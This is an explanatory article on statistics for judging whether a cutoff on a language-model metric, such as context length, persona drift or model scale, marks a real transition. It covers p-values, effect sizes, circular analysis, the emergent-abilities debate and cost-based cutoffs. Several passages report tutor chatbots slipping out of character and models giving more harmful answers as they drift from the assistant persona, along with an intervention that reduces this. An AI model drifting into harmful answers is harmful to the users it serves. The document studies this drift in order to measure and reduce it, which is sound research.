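# Testing whether a cutoff on a language-model behaviour metric marks a real transition

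## What a cutoff claim says and which statistics it uses

Researchers study how large language models behave by changing one quantity at a time, such as the length of the input, and recording how the answers change. Some report a cutoff, with normal operation below it and failure above. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), for instance, places a collapse in one model's performance between 40 and 50 percent of the maximum input length, and supports the claim with a p-value and an effect size. Engineers can use such a number to decide when to shorten documents or end conversations, so it matters whether the model's behaviour really changes there.

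In a cutoff claim, a model's behaviour (the outcome) changes from one kind to another at a particular value (the cutoff) of some other quantity (the control variable). The change is a transition if a smooth relation between the control variable and the outcome does not explain it.

Suppose a developer gives a model 300 company reports, each 2,000 to 100,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and asks one factual question about each. The answers are mostly right for the shorter reports and often wrong for the longer ones, and she concludes that the model breaks at 40,000 tokens. The control variable is report length, the outcome is whether the answer is right, and the cutoff is 40,000 tokens.

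Suppose a company's chatbot plays a patient tutor. Over a long conversation, a model can slip out of its original character, which researchers call persona drift. The company gives each conversation a drift score, which is close to 0 if the tutor still answers as it did at the start and rises the more its answers change. Reviewers who can't see the score read each conversation and mark it as a failure if the tutor has stopped teaching and just gives the solutions. The company announces that the tutor fails once drift passes 0.5.

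Existing drift scores are calculated in several ways. *SPASM* (2026) asks the model the same probe question at the start and again later, turns each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and takes the cosine distance between the two embeddings, which is zero when they point in the same direction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compare the model's internal activity when it plays other characters with its activity when it behaves as the default assistant, and measure where a given response falls along the line between the two. A value of 0.5 on one of these scales has no particular meaning on the other.

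The tutor claim is therefore incomplete until the company has said how it computes drift and described the rest of the set-up. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) includes the models being compared, the distribution of tasks and the scoring rule in the definition of an ability, and asks researchers to specify them before arguing about whether the ability changes sharply. "The model breaks at 40,000 tokens" doesn't specify the model, the reports, the type of question or who marked the answers.

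### Five claims in one sentence

"The tutor fails once drift passes 0.5" can mean that drift and failure are related, that the relation has a break, that the break is at 0.5 rather than 0.3, that 0.5 also holds for other prompts and models, or that 0.5 is a good point for the company to step in. It is easy to mistake one of these claims for another, but each needs its own evidence.

A relation between the metric and harm is the easiest claim to establish. Lu and colleagues had models play one of 275 roles in the first turn of a conversation, measured their position on the axis, and then asked a harmful question in the second turn. The further a model had moved from the default assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). This is decent evidence that drift and harm go together, but not that there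 is a break, because harm that rises steadily with drift can produce the same correlation.

To show a break, a researcher has to compare a gradual change with an abrupt one and find data on which the two predictions differ. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, try to do this for agents, meaning language models that carry out a task in many steps. Their agents move objects between rooms and containers, and the control variable is the number of things an agent has to track. Song and Cai reason that success should decline smoothly as this number grows if errors simply accumulate, but drop sharply if the agent has a limited capacity. They therefore test whether success drops by more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings, which is much stricter than testing whether it drops at all. A drop this large does not by itself establish a break, because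 their main grid has sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40, and a steep smooth curve can lose 30 points between 10 and 20. Finer scans around the boundary reduce this problem, and Song and Cai say they do not claim a phase transition in the physicist's strict sense.

The point where a curve crosses a halfway line can be unrelated to the mechanism under study. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, reanalysed public records of 6,400 groups of model agents that debated factual questions. The curve relating the share of agents who start out correct to the chance that the group ends up correct crossed 50 percent at a point that reflected the difficulty of the questions, although it looked like a tipping point. On easy questions, many agents start right and the group ends right; on hard ones, neither happens. Depending on the model,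 differences between questions accounted for 50 to 99.5 percent of the variation in the starting share. Within a single question, the correlation between start and finish fell to between 0.04 and 0.27. When Fukushima accounted for this by resampling whole questions instead of single debates, the uncertainty around the crossing point grew four- to tenfold, and differences between models could no longer be detected.

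A cutoff found in one model is at best a first guess for another, and it often fails to transfer even where the general pattern holds. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift in long programming sessions for 23 models from 10 organisations. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. In Song and Cai's object-moving task, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with 5 things to track and never with 20 or more, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini kept succeeding further into the grid.

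A cutoff can be useful even if the model doesn't change character there, because usefulness depends on what happens when somebody acts on the cutoff. Lu and colleagues also built an intervention that stops a model's internal activity from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis. They tried four limits and kept the one that gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful answers and preserving abilities. With the best settings, the rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on the ability tests.

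### Four shapes

The word "threshold" covers several kinds of curve. Fong, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *chngpt*, a software package for finding thresholds in vaccine data, write the simplest ones as formulas. With x for the control variable and c for the cutoff, a jump is

$$\text{outcome} = \alpha + \beta \cdot I(x > c),$$

where $I(x > c)$ is 1 above the cutoff and 0 otherwise. The tutor's failure rate might be 10 percent for every conversation with drift up to 0.5 and 60 percent for every conversation beyond. A kink is

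$$\text{outcome} = \alpha + \gamma x + \beta \cdot (x - c)_+,$$

where $(x - c)_+$ is zero up to the cutoff and grows as x − c after it. Here the level does not break but the slope does: the failure rate might stay at 10 percent up to 0.5 and then climb by 10 points for every further 0.1 of drift. A curve can also do both at once.

Many curves that look like jumps are steep but smooth. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) measured one such curve in a task where a model has to reproduce a text while replacing some of the words, and sometimes loses the text altogether. The odds of this collapse (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) grow roughly as the length of the text to the power 3.5, so each doubling of the length multiplies them by about 11. If the chance of collapse is 1 percent at some length, it is about 10 percent at twice that length, 56 percent at four times,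 and 94 percent at eight times. Someone who tested only at twice and eight times the original length would see the model go from mostly working to almost never working, although a single formula with no cutoff covers the whole range.

The fourth shape is bimodal, meaning that the outcomes fall into two clusters with little in between. Fukushima's groups of agents can behave like this. Each agent's answer depends smoothly on the messages it has read, but the agents also read each other, and under some conditions that feedback gives the group two stable states, a correct consensus and a wrong one. An average of 50 percent correct may then mean that half of the groups are right and half are wrong, with hardly any group divided. A researcher who suspects this has to plot the individual runs, because the average doesn't show it. Two clusters do not guarantee a sharp cutoff, since the share of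 runs in each may shift gradually as the control variable rises.

These shapes can be hard to tell apart. Fong and colleagues point out that a jump formula can usefully approximate a continuous process that shifts over a short span, so a good fit to the formula does not establish a jump. The scoring can also create a jump. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) includes a proof that a pass-or-fail score can go from 0 to 1 in a single step while the underlying quality improves in arbitrarily small steps.

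### Null hypothesis, p-value and effect size

Statistical tests start from a null hypothesis, an assumption specific enough that we can work out what the data would look like if it were true. The null hypothesis is often that two groups don't differ or that two variables are unrelated. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

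Suppose the company reviews 20 tutoring conversations, ten with low drift and ten with high drift. Two of the low-drift conversations and eight of the high-drift ones are failures. The null hypothesis is that drift is unrelated to failure. If the ten failures were assigned at random among the 20 conversations, a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 2, in either direction, would occur about 2.3 percent of the time, so p = 0.023. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is at most 0.05.

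In the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar explain that a p-value is neither the probability that the null hypothesis is true nor a measure of how large or important an effect is. They also object to treating 0.05 as a line between true and false, an objection that applies to many other cutoffs. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, trace part of the confusion to two incompatible theories that researchers have long mixed together. Ronald Fisher treated a small p-value as a reason to doubt the null hypothesis in the experiment at hand. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule that keeps the rate of errors low over many experiments, and they did not treat a single result as evidence.

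On either reading, a p-value is evidence only against the null hypothesis used to calculate it. The 2.3 percent above is a reason to doubt that drift and failure are unrelated, but not to doubt a smooth rise in failures, which was not part of the calculation.

An effect size measures how big a difference is. The most common one for two groups is Cohen's d, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, which divides the difference between the group averages by the typical spread within the groups:

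$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1 - 1)s_1^2 + (n_2 - 1)s_2^2}{n_1 + n_2 - 2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the averages, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of observations, and $s_p$ is the pooled standard deviation. If a model averages 80 points on short reports and 60 on long ones, with a standard deviation of 40 in both groups, d is 0.5. By Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, the same 20-point difference gives a d of 2.

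The same d can have very different p-values depending on the amount of data. With ten reports in each group, a d of 0.5 has a p-value of about 0.28 in the usual test for a difference in averages. With a hundred in each group, the p-value is about 0.0005. The formula for d also takes the two groups as given, so it doesn't account for how they were chosen or whether the outcome changes abruptly or gradually between them.

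### An example with no transition in it

With real models nobody knows the true curve, which makes it hard to tell when a statistic has misled. An artificial case gets around this. Imagine 200 conversations with the tutor, whose drift scores x are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The chance that a conversation fails is

$$P(\text{failure}) = 0.1 + 0.6x.$$

Conversations fail 10 percent of the time with no drift, 40 percent in the middle of the range, and 70 percent at the far end. Each additional 0.1 of drift adds six percentage points to the failure rate, anywhere on the scale. Failure rises with drift, but without a jump, kink or steep stretch, so no value of c marks a transition. The company may still have good reasons to restart conversations when drift gets high.

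An analyst who receives these data without the formula sees 200 drift scores, each marked as a failure or not, with about 80 failures in total. If she sorts the conversations by drift score and groups them in batches of 20, the expected number of failures rises by only about one from each batch to the next, while chance easily moves a batch's count by two in either direction. The plot will therefore have steps, and some of them will look like a cutoff. If she reports a transition, she will be wrong, whatever its p-value and effect size.

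### When the metric is also the outcome

The analyst does at least have two separate measurements, since a formula produces the drift score and reviewers identify the failures. The statistics would mean little if the same measurement were used both to form the groups and to compare them. Suppose the company sorts its conversations into "stable" and "drifted" by drift score, then reports that the drifted ones are much further from the tutor persona, as measured by that score. The difference is real and the p-value will be tiny, but the sorting guaranteed both. The developer with the company reports would make the same mistake if she grouped the lengths by whether accuracy was high or low, then tested whether accuracy differed between the groups.

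Statisticians call this circular analysis. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, illustrate it with brain cells that show no overall response to a manipulation. When researchers split the cells by how active they were beforehand, the less active cells become more active and the more active cells become less so. Noise alone can produce that pattern, because a cell that happened to be quiet at the first measurement will probably be closer to its average at the second. Makin and Orban de Xivry advise reviewers to be suspicious of implausibly large effect sizes, and circular comparisons of drift scores can easily produce a very large d.

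The overlap can be harder to see when the two measures have different names. A "persona consistency" rating and a drift score, for example, may both come from the same embeddings of the same answers, and then comparing one across groups defined by the other is largely circular too. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the position on the axis from the first turn of the conversation and having a second language model judge whether the answer in the next turn was harmful.

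## Three views of sharp changes: the model, the scoring, or chance between training runs

Researchers have mostly debated sharp changes that appear as the scale of training increases, and they have proposed three explanations. Something may change inside the model at the cutoff. The scoring may make a gradual improvement look steep. Or training runs may succeed or fail partly by chance, so a curve with only one run at each scale jumps between a run that failed and one that succeeded. With some adjustment, all three explanations also apply to cutoffs on drift or context length.

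### Abilities that appear with scale

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. By 2022 researchers knew that the average loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), text and computation. Some abilities didn't seem to improve as smoothly. The Google Research blog post *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose scores on adding multi-digit numbers stayed roughly at chance from 100 million to 13 billion parameters and then rose steeply.

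Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the curve for the smaller models. In their plots, performance stays near chance up to a critical scale and then climbs well above it, which they described as a phase transition. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero until 13 billion parameters, and those of Google's LaMDA until 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers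 thought its design might be the reason, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested.

Wei and colleagues did not regard these sizes as fixed. PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, had not, possibly because of better training data. They also recognised that scoring might partly explain the sharp rises. On six tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores were still flat. They doubted that this was a full explanation, since scores also rose sharply on multiple-choice tasks, where the model doesn't have to get every part of a long answer right.

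### A smooth improvement with a steep score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made scoring the main explanation. Suppose the right answer to a problem is ten tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others. An exact-match score gives credit only if all ten tokens are right, so the expected score is q multiplied by itself ten times:

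$$P(\text{exact match}) = q^{10}.$$

| Chance of getting one token right (q) | Average number of wrong tokens out of ten | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

As q rises from 0.50 to 0.70, the model's error rate falls by two fifths, but the score hardly changes. From 0.80 to 0.99, the score rises from 11 to 90 percent. The curve has no jumps or kinks. Its slope is $10q^9$, so an extra percentage point of q adds about 0.02 points to the score when q is 0.5 and about 4 points when q is 0.9.

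To bring in scale, Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N. With constants c > 0 and α < 0,

$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad q = e^{-\text{loss}(N)}, \qquad q^{10} = e^{-10\,(N/c)^{\alpha}}.$$

If the loss is 0.8 at 100 million parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size, the exact-match score is 0.03 percent at 100 million, 2 percent at 1 billion, 14 percent at 10 billion and 37 percent at 100 billion. These scores look like an ability that was absent and then appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but the formula still reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

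Small test sets and wide gaps between model sizes make the effect worse. With 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1 percent. A model with a q of 0.5 would have about a 91 percent chance of getting all 100 ten-token answers wrong and looking incapable. At the time, OpenAI offered GPT-3 models in four sizes, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so the curve had no points where much of the rise took place.

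Schaeffer and colleagues had these models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact-match scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer, the models improved steadily with size. With a larger test set, even the small models' exact-match scores were above chance. Scores also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula implies.

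This experiment is convincing because only the scoring and the number of questions changed. Schaeffer and colleagues also surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, using an emergence score that divides the total change in a curve by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. The score is high if a curve is nearly flat apart from one big step. At most 5 of 39 metrics ever produced a sharp curve. In a separate list of sharp curves that a researcher had picked out by hand, more than 92 percent came from either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The sharp rises disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the model's probabilities.

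The BIG-Bench counts are weaker evidence than the arithmetic. The 92 percent figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench curves that use those two metrics, since a very common metric would top the list anyway. However, Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the other metrics mostly show no sharp change. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, disputes that the claimed abilities "evaporate", and calls the emergence score of 100 that Schaeffer and colleagues required notably stringent. A threshold that high will leave few curves counted as sharp.

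Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent emergence in image models by changing the scoring. Small models got steadily better at recognising single handwritten characters, but the improvement looked sudden when the researchers counted only sets in which every character was right. They got the same effect with image compression by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen value. A sharp curve on a pass-or-fail score is therefore weak evidence of a sharp change in the model. It doesn't rule one out, though, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may have emergent abilities. Exact match can also be the right score when a partly correct answer is useless, such as an account number with one wrong digit.

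### A value of the training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) defend the idea of a real change, but they plot ability against pre-training loss instead of model size. Pre-training loss is the average loss on the general text from which a model first learns. They argue that size is a poor guide to ability because a small model trained on enough good text can outperform a large one. For example, Meta's LLaMA-13B did better on MMLU than GPT-3, which has over ten times as many parameters.

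They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on English and Chinese text and tested a snapshot about every 43 billion tokens, up to a total of 2.5 to 3 trillion. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens each. All took the same 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of school maths problems in English and in Chinese. With performance rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, Du and colleagues write this as

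$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(\text{loss}) & \text{if loss} < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where η is the cutoff and f rises as the loss falls. They describe the climb as gradual, so the claim is about a kink and not a jump.

To answer Schaeffer and colleagues, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with a continuous metric, the probability the models gave to the correct option. Performance still started to improve at about the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues give a good reason not to read that as progress. Suppose two models ignore the question, and one always answers A with full confidence while the other gives each of the four options a probability of 25 percent. If each letter is correct equally often, the first has a Brier score of 1.5 and the second 0.75, where lower is better. Only a score below 0.75 is therefore a sign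 of ability. Du and colleagues suspect that only the largest model did better than chance in the LaMDA results too, but they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores.

They have a weaker case for a break at 2.2. They read the value off the plotted curves and don't compare the kink with a smooth curve that starts flat and bends upwards in the same region. Switching to a continuous metric doesn't settle which shape is right, because a continuous metric can have either a kink or a smooth bend.

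Du and colleagues also point to weaker correlations between loss and performance on the four tests. The linear correlation is −0.83 to −0.90 on these, compared with −0.96 to −0.99 on the other eight, but any curved relation weakens a linear correlation. The rank correlation, which measures only how consistently scores rise as the loss falls, is −0.975 for the English maths problems, about the same as for a reading test with no supposed cutoff. If the maths scores had only fluctuated around zero for a long stretch, the rank correlation should have been weaker, so the scores may have been rising slowly before the loss reached 2.2.

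The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on these four tests, so among the models that Du and colleagues trained, the rise comes from three training runs. Each run supplied many snapshots, but snapshots from the same run are not independent. Du and colleagues also note that the loss depends on the training text and on how the software splits it into tokens, so other developers cannot adopt the figure of 2.2.

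### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the text in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so two models with the same design and data but different seeds can turn out differently. Large runs are expensive, so plots of performance against size usually show a single run at each size.

To see what those plots leave out, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer (the parts of a model that pick out which earlier tokens to use) from 1 to 12, and trained 200 models at each size, each from a different random seed. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of successful runs and one of failed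 runs. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The average accuracy and the share of runs with more than 20 percent accuracy rose much more gradually, except for a sudden increase between two and three layers.

Training only one model at each size can make a gradual change look sharp. Suppose a laboratory trains one model at each of five sizes, and the chances of success are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, from smallest to largest. There is a 57 percent chance that the smaller models all fail and the larger ones all succeed. The switch can fall in any of the four gaps between sizes, so laboratories using identical methods could report different cutoffs. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where models learned to count from one number to another, one random seed gave a sharp jump and another gave a nearly straight line.

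Exact match could have created the two clusters, since it counts a nearly correct answer as a failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the addition runs using the loss on each answer's worst token, averaged over all problems. This measure changes continuously with the model's predictions, and the two clusters remained.

They couldn't afford to train hundreds of large models from scratch, so they imitated separate runs. They took the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most copies scored close to zero on MMLU. With 10 percent, the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one at 25 percent or more. With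 over 20 percent, all 80 copies scored about 25 percent or above. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reached that level consistently with only 10 percent MMLU questions.

Guessing would give 25 percent on this exam, so a copy that scores near zero is failing to give valid answers. The two clusters therefore mainly separate copies that learned the answer format from copies that didn't. This difference in behaviour is real, but much narrower than the exam's name suggests. The 80 copies also started with nearly all their parameters in common, so they only approximate independent runs.

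Zhao and colleagues used the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan published in 1985, to check that the clusters were not an accident of the sample. The null hypothesis is that the values come from a distribution with a single peak. The test uses a curve that shows, for each of the 80 values, the share of values at or below it. For a distribution with one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. With two clusters, it is steep, then almost flat across the gap, then steep again, and no single-peaked distribution has a curve that follows it closely. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the observed curve and the closest single-peaked one. Its maximum is 0.25, when half the values are at one point and half at another.

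The p-value comes from comparing this dip with the dips in random samples from a flat distribution, the usual reference case for a single peak. With 80 values, about one in twenty such samples has a dip above roughly 0.05. Zhao and colleagues ran the test on the continuous loss for the copies trained with 10 percent MMLU questions and got a p-value below 0.001. This is strong evidence against a single cluster in that setting. It doesn't show how many clusters there are, or that the share of successful runs changes abruptly from one setting to the next.

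They found the same kind of split in grammar. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct English rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, and a wrong one, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. When 10 percent of the other training sentences had a structure that favours the correct rule, average accuracy on new sentences jumped from near zero to about 80 percent. But not all of the 80 runs improved. Some followed the correct rule most or all of the time, and others followed the wrong one.

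The Qwen2.5 results also pose a problem for Du and colleagues. Across the 80 copies, the distribution of overall training loss had one smooth hump, while the losses on the exam fell into clusters. This suggests that models with similar overall losses can differ in whether they have an ability, at least near the point where it first appears. Three training runs would be too few to show this split.

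Zhao and colleagues think chance is only part of the explanation. In the addition task, the cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly once models had three layers or two heads per layer, which they take to be the minimum capacity the task requires. This was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a study with one run per size would probably have missed it and placed the cutoff too high.

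### Experiments that separate the explanations

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the question as a dispute between Wei and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues that emergence in neural networks is genuine and that the debate over metrics and loss values misses the nature of emergence, but his argument doesn't help locate a cutoff. Experiments that keep the scoring fixed and change something in the model are more useful for that.

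*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Pythia, a family of open language models with ten complete training runs at each of several sizes. These runs started from scratch, so they test the role of chance better than the Qwen2.5 copies do. All ten runs learned to continue a repeated sequence at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some runs of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned the task at very different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

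Baherwani and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct next token, which stayed very low and then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next. The $q^{10}$ effect can't explain this rise, because the probability is a continuous measure of a single token. Most snapshots are 1,000 training steps apart, out of 143,000, so the rise is certainly fast, though it may be smooth at a finer resolution.

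Baherwani and colleagues then copied attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, from the snapshot after the rise into the one before it. Copying the patterns from 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The recovery is probably somewhat inflated, because they chose the heads that had the largest effect on the same prompt. The result is still good evidence that the rise reflects something the model has learned.

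A second experiment is even stronger evidence against a pure scoring explanation. Small models had to work out, for each of 16 output bits, whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. Their loss stayed level for long periods and dropped suddenly each time they learned which inputs mattered for another output. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the models' attention towards the right inputs, the models learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The scoring was the same, so the sudden drops in this task came from the difficulty of finding the right inputs.

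Baherwani and colleagues studied one prompt at a time because the moment of learning varies slightly between prompts. If a model learns each of a thousand questions abruptly but at different times, its average score can rise smoothly. A smooth average, even on a continuous metric, therefore does not prove that the change is gradual on each question.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) also used a score that gives credit for near misses, in this case squared error. A small model read several interleaved series of numbers and had to predict how each one continued. It learned fairly early to continue a series after seeing one new value, but it learned to pick up the right series from its label alone only much later in training. Daniels and colleagues saw a similar delay between the first and second tokens of translated answers in snapshots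 of OLMo, an open language model. Like Baherwani and colleagues, they measured change over training time, and an abrupt change during training doesn't by itself imply a cutoff in model size.

Abrupt changes are not always unpredictable, either. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) concerns attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The number of training updates before they appear follows a simple formula,

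$$U = e^{13.54}\, B^{-0.47}\, C^{-0.59},$$

where B is the number of texts per update and C is their length in tokens. Doubling B reduces the wait by about 28 percent, and doubling C by about a third. Over three seeds, the formula explained 97 percent of the variation on average. Here a developer could predict the timing of a change in the model from two settings chosen before training.

All three explanations can be true of the same ability. Suppose each run learns a skill abruptly, at a partly random time, and larger models tend to learn it sooner. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the share of successful runs will rise gradually with model size. A plot with one run at each size may still show a jump, and a strict pass mark can make that jump steeper.

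### What each explanation implies for a cutoff

The explanations differ most clearly in what should happen when somebody scores the same outputs again or trains the model again.

| Source of the sharp change | Same outputs, scored with partial credit | Same model, trained with new seeds | What determines the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The change stays sharp | It returns at about the same value | A property of the model, such as its capacity |
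| The scoring | The change becomes gradual | It returns at about the same value | The length of the answer and the pass mark |
| Chance between runs | Successful and failed runs stay apart | It moves from run to run | Which runs happened to succeed |

Partial credit is the easiest check to run, because it needs no new training and often no new outputs. Suppose the developer with the company reports asks the model for a ten-digit registration number, which it produces one digit per token. Its accuracy on each digit falls in a straight line from 99 percent for reports of 2,000 tokens to 80 percent for reports of 100,000. If errors are independent, the share of completely correct numbers drops below half at about 31,000 tokens. For a five-digit number, it drops below half at about 64,000. The developer would report two different cutoffs for the same model and the same steady decline. The choice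 of distance measure can similarly move a cutoff on a drift score.

The developer has only one finished model, so she can't tell whether the same model trained with another seed would have begun to fail at the same length. Asking each question many times and comparing the reports will only show how much the answers vary within that model. To measure the effect of chance between runs, she would need other training runs, such as the ten that exist for each of the smaller Pythia models, up to 410 million parameters. Other companies' models are a poorer substitute because they also differ in design and data.

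## The view that a cutoff is a decision rule and needs no transition

The company with the tutor may not care which of these explanations is right. It needs a number to decide when to end a conversation and start a new one, even if failures rise steadily with drift. On this view, a cutoff is good or bad because of what happens when people act on it.

Doctors have long argued about the same problem. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* (Giannoni, Baruah et al., 2014) distinguishes the value that best divides patients into high and low risk from the value at which a doctor should change the treatment. Its example is heart failure, where patients who take up less oxygen during hard exercise are more likely to die. Suppose the risk of death on drugs falls smoothly as oxygen uptake rises, while the risk from a heart transplant is the same for everyone.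 A transplant is then safer below the uptake at which the two risks are equal, and drugs are safer above it. Nothing changes abruptly in patients' bodies at that cutoff, and better drugs would lower it.

### The cost rule

If the company restarts a conversation that would have gone well, the student loses the thread for no reason. Call the cost of this false alarm $C_{fp}$ (fp for false positive). If the company lets a conversation run and the tutor fails, that is a miss, with cost $C_{fn}$ (fn for false negative). Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing and that a restart always prevents the failure. When the probability of failure is p, restarting costs $(1-p)\,C_{fp}$ on average and carrying on costs $p\,C_{fn}$. The company should restart when carrying on costs more:

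$$p\,C_{fn} > (1-p)\,C_{fp}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{fn}}.$$

In the artificial example, p = 0.1 + 0.6x, and this one straight line gives different cutoffs depending on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the company should act when p exceeds 0.5, which happens at a drift score of 0.67. If a miss is three times as bad, it should act when p exceeds 0.25, at a drift score of 0.25. If a miss is nine times as bad, it should restart every conversation with any drift.

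A real jump would make the cutoff easier to choose. If the failure rate jumped from 10 to 60 percent at a drift score of 0.5, then 0.5 would be the best cutoff for anyone who thinks a miss is between two thirds and nine times as bad as a false alarm. People who disagree within that range could still agree on the cutoff, which they can't do when the failure rate rises in a straight line.

Correct decisions usually cost something too. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give the general rule, in which $C_{tp}$ is the cost of acting when action is needed and $C_{tn}$ the cost of rightly doing nothing:

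$$p > \frac{C_{fp}-C_{tn}}{C_{fp}+C_{fn}-C_{tp}-C_{tn}}.$$

They apply it to a model that predicts whether a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. They score each outcome by the rough percentage of patients who die or suffer serious harm: 95 for a missed cancer, 5 for an unnecessary operation, 15 for a cancer that doctors find and treat, and 0 for a healthy patient left alone. These scores give a cutoff of 5/85, or about 6 percent. In the same data, a cutoff of 31 percent gives the fewest errors.

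The rule only works if the predicted probabilities are right. If both mistakes are equally bad and correct decisions do no harm, the rule gives a cutoff of 50 percent, which should then have produced the fewest errors. But the figures that Wynants and colleagues report imply that roughly 60 percent of the women with a predicted risk between 31 and 50 percent had cancer, so the model was underestimating the risk in that range.

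The company also has to know what effect a restart has. It can't learn this from a curve of failures against drift in conversations that nobody interrupted. Giannoni and colleagues recommend a randomised trial among patients near the suspected cutoff, to find where outcomes with and without treatment cross. The company could similarly restart a random half of its conversations at various drift scores and compare the results.

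### Several cutoffs from the same data

Researchers often choose the cutoff by a statistical criterion, without specifying how bad each kind of error is. Most of these criteria use sensitivity, the share of failed conversations that score above the cutoff, and specificity, the share of successful conversations that score at or below it. Lowering the cutoff catches more failures but also interrupts more successful conversations, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

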